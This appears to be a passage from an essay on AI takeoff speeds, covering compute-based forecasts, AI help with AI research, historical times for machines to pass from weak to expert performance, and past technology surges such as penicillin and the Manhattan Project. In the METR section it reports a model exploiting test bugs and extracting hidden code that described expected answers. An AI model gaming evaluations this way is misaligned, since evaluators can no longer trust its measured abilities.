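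This favours a weak, poorly funded system. Its developers may already know of methods that help most at a scale they can't afford, so new money would buy the compute that makes those methods worth using. For a developer who already trains at the largest scale, the money and the methods are harder to separate. If its compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that work at a fixed scale, and they might do better than the 1.09-fold figure implies, because until now they have had little reason to look for such methods.

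### Davidson's model

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) combined investment, hardware and methods to estimate how long takeoff would last, measured as the time between AI that can readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that can automate all of them. Davidson weighted tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that a firm could profitably hand the task over to AI within a year.

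The model measures a training run in effective compute, which is the compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of 2020:

effective compute = money spent × computing per dollar × efficiency of methods

The time between a weaker and a stronger system then depends on two numbers:

years = gap in effective compute / combined growth rate

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example in which the stronger system needs a million times as much effective compute as the weaker one. Spending grows at 30 per cent a year, computing per dollar at 40 per cent and the efficiency of methods at 40 per cent. These are continuous rates, so they add up, and effective compute grows at 110 per cent a year. Dividing the natural logarithm of a million, 13.8, by 1.1 gives about 13 years to close the gap. If spending stopped growing, it would take about 17 years.

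In the full model, these rates rise with spending on hardware and software research, but with diminishing returns, as in the research formula above. Davidson put spending on hardware and AI software research at about $120 billion a year. He expects it to rise sharply once AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, because such a system could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The AI also starts doing some of the research itself.

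In a shorter post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 to 100 per cent would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year in this period, and possibly a hundredfold. The increase would take just under six years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. His central guess was about three years, with a 15 per cent chance of less than one year and a 40 per cent chance of more than five. He warned that further evidence could easily change these numbers.

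Recent growth in effective compute would be almost fast enough to meet his central guess without any help from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, which would close a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years. This assumes that training compute keeps growing at that rate. It also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict.

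The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson discusses a comparison with evolution that suggests the gap is small. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', but humans have at most twice as long to learn. A developer who makes a model three times larger usually also gives it three times the data, so the step in ability might be even larger than the one from chimpanzees to humans. But the gap could be large because AI's skills are very uneven. AI might automate a fifth of all work early, because those tasks suit it, and then take much longer to automate tasks that need skills it lacks.

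A system at the 20 per cent mark might still be worse than people at most tasks, so it could count as weak, but it would be far more useful than GPT-3. Davidson thought that the AI of 2023 couldn't readily automate even 1 per cent of cognitive tasks. His three years start at the 20 per cent mark, so they don't include the time needed to reach it.

### An 18-month path

The 18-month path in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) is faster than Davidson's, but it also begins later, with AI that already automates machine-learning engineering. Its length is an assumption, because Gan adjusted a constant in his model until the path matched the AI Futures Project's 18 months. In simplified form, the model is:

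pace of improvement = research productivity of the AI × (compute used for research)^(1/2)

The other important inputs are assumptions too. Research compute doubles every six months, so with an exponent of one half, its contribution to the pace doubles every year. The AI's research productivity rises tenfold from the start of the path to the end. The model then implies that developers take about 15 months to climb the first half of the capability scale and three months to climb the second.

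Solving the same equation with one or both of these kinds of growth removed shows how much the 18 months depend on them:

| | AI's research productivity rises tenfold | It stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Compute stays level | 32 months | 81 months |

The equation doesn't include human researchers, because by this stage AI has taken over their engineering work. The 18-month path starts after human researchers have largely stopped limiting progress, so it is no evidence about how quickly people could improve a weak system. Davidson's model is more useful for that because it at least tries to derive the time from separate estimates, though some of them are guesses.

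### How much AI already helps

AI systems have only recently begun to help their developers much. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Cunningham and colleagues report much larger benefits since then. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about four times, and by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were adding roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

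Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI can run. In *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*, Favaro and Wright (2026) divided the company's work on new models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. But as Tadepalli points out, they published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or the rating of each one, so outsiders can't check the result.

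Even if AI fully took over a quarter of the staff's work, the same staff could do only about a third more. Even a true fourfold gain in researchers' productivity might not speed up progress much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes to research in that proportion, quadrupling its productivity raises total research input by a factor of about 1.6. If progress grows with the square root of research input, it then becomes only about a quarter faster.

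Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in staff or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 points to the index. Because ideas get harder to find, developers then need twice the research input to maintain the same rate of progress. With staff and compute fixed, the better AI has to supply that extra input, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

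Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has recently added about 9 per cent to research productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released when AI gave engineers little measurable help. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, and the true gain is probably smaller. To meet the 15 per cent threshold, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same period. They conclude that the acceleration doesn't yet sustain itself but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

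This conclusion depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If methods become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times, while research input still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated current gain. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research input is growing much faster than headcounts suggest, each unit produces less progress and the threshold is higher.

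Tadepalli reached a less definite result by separating two ways AI can help: learning to do more kinds of research task, and doing more work per chip on the tasks it has already learned. He argues that neither is enough on its own. If AI does half the tasks instantly, people still have to do the other half. If it learns every task but runs no more efficiently, a fixed number of chips has to cover all the work.

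Tadepalli estimated the spread of AI across tasks from METR's time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time. On his figures, each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. That seems fast enough for acceleration to sustain itself, but progress in efficiency is close to the borderline. Both were fast enough in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against treating this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. Acceleration sustained itself in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could slow progress even if AI did all the thinking.

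The argument about weak AI doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, though any help from AI makes developers faster. The weak system itself can't provide that help at first, and GPT-3's developers got almost none from GPT-3. But developers building a weak robot-control system today can use much stronger language models to write code and analyse results from the first day. This wouldn't speed up the physical tests, because the robot would still take just as long to fold each shirt.

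## How long AI systems took to pass from weak to expert performance

AI systems have gone from poor to expert performance at several games and on many tests. The dates show how long developers took, and sometimes how much effort they needed.

### Timing machines across the human range

AI Impacts looked for the year machines first matched a human beginner at a task and the year they first matched or beat the best people. The crossing time is the number of years between them.

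| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years (AI Impacts gives 21) |
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Some of these dates are much better supported than others. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, under which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them. Beginners rate about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882. The start date comes from a graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it. For the end date, AI Impacts chose 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and the top human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. It rejected 1997,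 when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one short match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall.

Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956, but it is unclear how well it played. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, AI Impacts infers that it was at least as good as a beginner, partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose after shareholders saw it. AI Impacts sets the end date at the match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw.

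Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that Go programs were better than beginners by 1987. The date when they surpassed the best human players is more certain. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version could beat that version in 89 of 100 games.

For StarCraft, a real-time war game, Korzekwa (2020) based the start date on private discussions with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one strong professional, who was not the world's best. The two dates also refer to different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel.

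ImageNet has by far the shortest crossing time, but also the narrowest human range. The task is to name what a photograph shows, with five guesses allowed. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five volunteers, whose median score was 81 per cent, and the trained level on one person who had practised on a few hundred images and had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. People do not spend ten years mastering ImageNet, as they do with chess. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* instead measured the time from twice the human error rate to half of it, and found that this took four years. It also found that programs for limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, took 18 years to go from above average to unbeatable.

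These totals are a poor test of the argument about weak AI, because hardly anyone funded the work for most of those decades. Christopher Strachey, for example, wrote the first draughts program in his spare time. The argument is that progress will be fast after a system attracts serious resources, so a better test would measure only the time from that point.

### From serious effort to the top

The effort that produced Deep Blue began in 1985, when Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, started designing a chip that generated chess moves. He and a few other students built a machine called ChipTest, and then Deep Thought, which beat a grandmaster in 1988. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell the next year. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997, 12 years after Hsu started and eight years after IBM hired him.

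The team was small, with three core engineers, so most of the extra resources went into hardware. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) reports that the 1997 machine had 480 chess chips and examined 100 million to 200 million positions a second. By AI Impacts' stricter standard, the climb ended only in 2006, long after IBM had retired Deep Blue. Ordinary computers caught up separately. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* shows the best program for home computers rising from a rating of 1,631 in 1984 to above the human record in 2005.

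Progress in Go was faster. DeepMind started AlphaGo in 2014, the year Google bought the company. AlphaGo beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists 20 authors. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs.

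AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, learned without any human games (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. A single training run therefore went from random moves to superhuman play in a day and a half, but DeepMind had needed about three years to find the method.

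A strong player of both chess and Go, commenting on Scott Alexander's *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* (2017), explained why chess programs improved more steadily than Go programs. Faster computers let chess programs look more moves ahead with much the same method. In Go, counting territory a few turns ahead is almost useless, so programs needed new methods, which arrived in jumps.

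The table compares the total time taken to pass from weak to expert performance with the time from the start of serious effort to a top-level result. Rare Pike's *Checkers and Computers* gives the date when Jonathan Schaeffer began work on Chinook.

| Game | Serious effort | Top-level result | Years of effort | Total crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1989 | 1994 | 5 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1985 | 1997 | 12 | about 49 |
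| Go | 2014 | 2016 | 2 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 2016 | 2018 | 2 | about 20 |

The shorter times fit the argument, but they make it look stronger than it is. Companies are more likely to start a project when success looks close. Go programs could already beat most amateurs in 2014, and a chess machine called Belle had earned the rank of master in 1983, two years before Hsu began, so these projects covered only the upper part of the human range. The table also leaves out games and tasks where serious efforts failed.

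### Mathematics from school to research

Language models have crossed more of the range in mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving with the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from school competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5 per cent of them. Several people also tried 20 of the problems. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent.

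In June 2022 Google's Minerva model reached 50 per cent, and in September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 95 per cent on a sample of 500 problems. Models therefore went from scoring below the doctoral student to scoring above the medallist in a little over two years, and took about four years to get there from GPT-3's score. The two people's scores are imprecise because they are based on only twenty problems, but the gap between them is large.

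The olympiad has six problems worth a total of 42 points. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28, enough for a silver medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The systems then took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six. A year later a version of Google's Gemini scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold, working from the ordinary text within the contestants' time limit. The seven extra points understate the improvement because the later system worked under much stricter conditions.

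Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later. Between the two scores, Epoch AI found many errors in the original 50 problems and replaced them with a corrected set of 43. The correction can't account for much of the gain. Astra solved 42 problems, and would still have scored 84 per cent if the set had included seven more and it had failed them all.

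Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026) reports a more striking result from that November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge. The proof was first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The claim is extraordinary and this account comes from one newsletter, so mathematicians need to confirm it. If the proof is right, AI has helped solve the problem that Byrnes used as an example of how long people can fail to find a valuable result.

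### When the test changes

Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles follow a similar pattern. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the second version in March 2025, leading models solved about 3 per cent of the puzzles, while the average person solved about 60 per cent. Less than a year later, Google reported 77 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third version, released in March 2026, puts the model in small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5 per cent at launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July.

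Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that included features designed by OpenAI, and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, manages its notes and carries out its actions. The rise from 0.5 per cent in March to 99.9 per cent in September therefore partly reflects better software around the model. With the standard harness, the rise to 62.7 per cent in six months is still very fast.

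Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, also exaggerates progress. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new questions to match a popular test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, but the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

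Wrong answer keys, such as those in MMLU, usually have the opposite effect because they prevent models from getting a full score. Correcting the keys makes the score jump without any change in the model.

The choice of questions matters more than any of these. Designers of a new test usually pick questions that current models fail, so scores start near zero, regardless of how a human beginner would score. On the ARC puzzles, which most people find fairly easy, a model that rises from 3 to 60 per cent has only reached the level of the average person. A model that scores 5 per cent on Tier 4 problems is already well inside the expert range, because most people couldn't begin to solve one.

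A new test can also make the same models look weak again. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of realistic tasks from 11 fields, each with an eight-hour limit. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12 per cent, and every model scored zero on the legal tasks. Safety filters caused some of the failures. When SemiAnalysis left out the three fields where filters blocked the models, Astra moved from third place to first.

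### METR's time horizons

METR tries to avoid the problem of tests that run out by measuring tasks in human time. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. This is equivalent to:

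chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a three-hour task.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
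| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's first estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put the newer pace at tenfold a year, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

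In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

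The interval is so wide because METR had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 in the range that mattered for models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of them were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which developers train their models to do anyway. Cheating made later results even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

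Automatic scoring also overstates how well models perform. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Code may pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

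Results from inside the AI companies show the same gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finished real research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By this measure, the agents' 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work was still under four hours in October, though METR had estimated one model's horizon at 16 hours or more that spring. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. He is probably right that they exaggerate it, but agents also improved quickly on real tasks. If the log odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising at the same rate, agents would succeed at 90 per cent of them about 16 months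 after October.

METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

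### Cars and household robots

Well-funded projects have not always progressed so quickly. In March 2004 DARPA, the US defence research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and the best entry went about seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its own project in 2009 and had spent $1.1 billion by the end of 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech* (2017). In October 2020 the project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in part of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo didn't take the public onto motorways until late 2025.

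Waymo's cars now seem safer than human drivers where they operate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Google had begun the project about 16 years earlier. Other companies spent heavily and failed, including General Motors, which put more than $10 billion into Cruise before giving up on robotaxis in December 2024.

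Driving took AI systems so long partly because people are reliable at it. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles will seem excellent to anyone who rides in it for a month, but it still needs a person at the wheel. Like the unsupervised system that has to get 98 per cent of steps right, it earns almost nothing until its reliability passes a very high threshold. Developers also need an enormous number of miles to find the rare situations in which the car fails.

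Robots have made even less progress with housework. In 2010 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed a robot to fold towels it had never seen before. It folded all 50 towels but took about 25 minutes on each. Honda began working on walking robots in 1986 and stopped developing its best-known one, ASIMO, in 2018 without selling one for the home. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates machines as less dexterous than people except at specific tasks.

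Investors began putting large sums into general-purpose robots only recently. Physical Intelligence, which showed a robot folding laundry in 2024, raised $400 million that year and $600 million the next. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a person remotely controlled everything she saw it do. Housework is weaker evidence against the argument than driving because developers have had ample money to work on it for only a few years.

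### From the village idiot to Einstein

Chess and driving are relevant to a long-running dispute about how widely human ability varies. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein in that order on a scale of intelligence, with the last two almost touching. Yudkowsky reasoned that all humans have brains of nearly the same design, whereas a chimpanzee's is noticeably different.

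The essay is about differences between minds and doesn't give dates, but many readers concluded from it that AI would pass quickly from average human ability to the highest. As Alexander put it, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. He found this convincing until he saw AI Impacts' figures for chess and Go, and then considered several explanations for why machines had taken decades to cover the human range in those games.

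One possible explanation for AI's slow progress through the human range is that people use their brains very inefficiently for chess, which evolution never prepared them for. A bad player might use only a tiny fraction of the brain's power, leaving room for huge differences between players. This explanation fits driving less well, because evolution did prepare people for the sight and movement that driving relies on. Self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when Alexander wrote. Another explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their average stays in the human range for years. A third is that the human range is wide. Grace suggested that harmful mutations could make people with the same basic brain design differ greatly in ability.

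Critics could object more directly by pointing to language models. By 2023 GPT-4 could beat many people on school and professional exams, but three years later models still lacked judgement that any competent researcher has. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had underestimated the distance from weak to expert performance. He added that models had perhaps reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with GPT-4o or o1, and that the crossing had so far taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history.

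Five years is short compared with 75, but much longer than the weeks or hours in which Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Critics say many of his circle's other predictions depended on that speed. The argument about weak AI doesn't depend on it, because five years is still much shorter than a human childhood.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that language models are the wrong test. Like Byrnes, they think a model that imitates people improves quickly at first and then slowly, and they add that the internet contains far more ordinary writing than brilliant writing. Language models may also make up for poor reasoning with vast knowledge, in which case they never matched the village idiot in the sense Yudkowsky intended. One difficulty for this reply is that METR's horizons show no slowdown after models reached roughly human level at short tasks,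 and grew faster after 2024 than before.

Uneven skills also help explain how long AI systems took to reach expert performance. While a program is much weaker than people, its results depend mostly on what it does best, but once it nears expert level, opponents can exploit what it does worst. Chess computers were superhuman at short tactical sequences long before they could beat a world champion, because their long-term planning lagged. A language model that knows more law than any lawyer can still lose a case by missing a decisive fact. Near expert level, developers have to fix a system's worst weaknesses, and extra training on what it already does well hardly helps.

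## What surges of effort achieved in other technologies

Governments have several times put huge resources into technologies that barely worked. Some of these efforts succeeded within three years, while others had not reached their goal after fifty years. The size of an effort seems to have mattered less than how much researchers already knew when it began.

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in London in 1928, but nobody managed to purify it, and for a decade few people worked on it. A team at Oxford began studying it in 1939 and showed a year later that it protected mice against deadly bacteria. In February 1941 the team gave it to a policeman with a severe infection. He improved remarkably within days, but the supply ran out and he died, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

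Penicillin worked before the surge began, but nobody could make enough of it. By June 1942 the American programme had treated eleven patients. The following year the US War Production Board took charge of expanding production. It chose 21 companies from more than 175 and gave them top priority for building materials.

| Year | American output (billions of units) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
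| 1945 | more than 6,800 |
| 1949 | 133,229 |

Penicillin output rose more than 300-fold in two years. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than 10 cents in 1949.

Better methods contributed as much as new factories did. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling, raised the penicillin yield tenfold. They also found a strain of the mould that would grow throughout a deep tank, not only on the surface of a liquid. Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that tanks cut the minimum growing time from six days to three. Much of the expertise already existed. The Peoria scientists were working on growing fungi when the Oxford researchers arrived in July 1941, and work on penicillin started the next day, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin Opening the Era of Antibiotics*.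 Pfizer had been using similar methods for about twenty years to make citric acid.

A second wartime effort to produce penicillin failed. Hundreds of British and American chemists tried to make the drug artificially, without the mould, but the molecule was complex and unstable. Time's *Man-Made Penicillin* reported that a team at Cornell, building on the wartime work, made a little of one variety in 1946. By then, mould grown in tanks supplied the market. Both efforts had the same goal and the same eager customer, so the most likely reason for their different results is that making penicillin artificially was much harder than growing it.

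The surge probably brought penicillin forward by a few years. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) describes how researchers in the Netherlands, which Germany occupied for most of the war, developed their own production methods and had penicillin on sale in 1946. They did this without the American programme's resources, but produced far less.

### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. By 1941 a British committee had calculated that about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb, but nobody had separated close to that much. Plutonium, the alternative, was even scarcer. In September 1942 chemists in Chicago weighed a sample of a plutonium compound at less than three millionths of a gram.

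The US Army had just taken over the work, which became the Manhattan Project. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost around $23 billion in 2018 prices, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). In July 1945 it tested a bomb containing about 6 kilograms of plutonium, roughly two billion times as much as the 1942 sample. Chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight over the previous thousand years, while the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

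More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the sites that produced uranium-235 and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs. This supports the view of a contributor to *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that people attribute the bomb's sudden arrival to physics and overlook the work of scaling up production. The project could also afford to try several methods at once, while a poorer one would have had to try them one after another. It used three ways of enriching uranium while also making plutonium, and when its simplest design for a plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, it switched to another.

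The atomic bomb is a less exact parallel to weak AI than penicillin is, because it had no weak early version. An explosive chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The government paid for the project based on calculations, as Christiano expects investors in AI to do.

### COVID-19 vaccines

In January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, no company had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus or one made from messenger RNA. The fastest vaccine development until then, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years. Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech less than eleven months after the sequence was published, and the United States followed nine days later. In a trial of about 43,000 people, 162 who received a placebo fell ill with COVID-19, compared with eight who received the vaccine.

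The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed about $18 billion in 2020. Much of it paid for manufacturing doses without waiting for trials to show whether they worked. Pfizer took no government research money, but it had a $1.95 billion advance order.

Most of the science predated the pandemic. Researchers had studied two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and already knew which protein to target. In 2017 a group that included American government scientists published a way to hold the protein in the right shape. Moderna and its government partners settled on their vaccine's design within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence, so nearly all of the eleven months went on testing and manufacture.

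Money didn't make every Covid-19 vaccine work. Merck abandoned both of its candidates, and CureVac's, which also used messenger RNA, was only about 48 per cent effective. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments and charities have since spent billions of dollars, but HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and forty years later there was still no licensed vaccine.

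### Fusion power and cancer

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does. The annual US budget for the main approach, which holds hot gas in a magnetic field, rose in the 1970s from roughly $30 million to more than $300 million, not adjusted for inflation. In 1980 Congress set the goal of a demonstration plant by about 2000, but there is still no commercial fusion power station.

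Researchers usually measure fusion performance by multiplying the gas's density, its temperature and how long it holds its heat. This product rose about 10,000-fold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. But reactors still produced less energy than they used, so there was none to sell and the improvement brought in no income. In 1997 the JET reactor in England briefly produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while using 24 megawatts to heat the gas.

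Supporters of fusion can fairly say that the surge ended too soon. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan that showed when a demonstration reactor might run at different levels of funding. The plan projected a reactor by 1990 with the largest budget and none at all with the smallest. Actual spending later fell below even the smallest budget, after inflation. So fusion is better evidence that funders may lose patience with a hard problem than that money can't speed up work on one. Each test also takes a very long time. The partners in ITER, a giant reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect to begin research on it in 2034.

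Cancer research kept its funding after an initial surge. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled in five years, from about $230 million. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by the US bicentennial in 1976. The age-adjusted cancer death rate rose until 1991 and did not fall below its 1971 level until about 2000. By 2022 it was about a third below its peak, partly because fewer people smoked.

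The biologist Sol Spiegelman warned that an all-out effort to cure cancer would be like trying to land on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Researchers didn't show until 1976 that a cancer-causing gene in a virus had come from a normal gene in healthy animals, a finding that became central to understanding the disease. Progress was much faster where doctors already had a promising drug. After they added cisplatin to existing treatments in the 1970s, advanced testicular cancer went from usually fatal to usually curable.

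### Renewable energy

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace looked for a general relationship between funding and progress. She chose renewable energy before knowing what she would find, partly because it came early in a database of technology performance and partly because she expected its funding to have been unstable. Research funding in the richer countries had risen steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the performance curves showed surprisingly little sign of the increase, and some were "shockingly straight".

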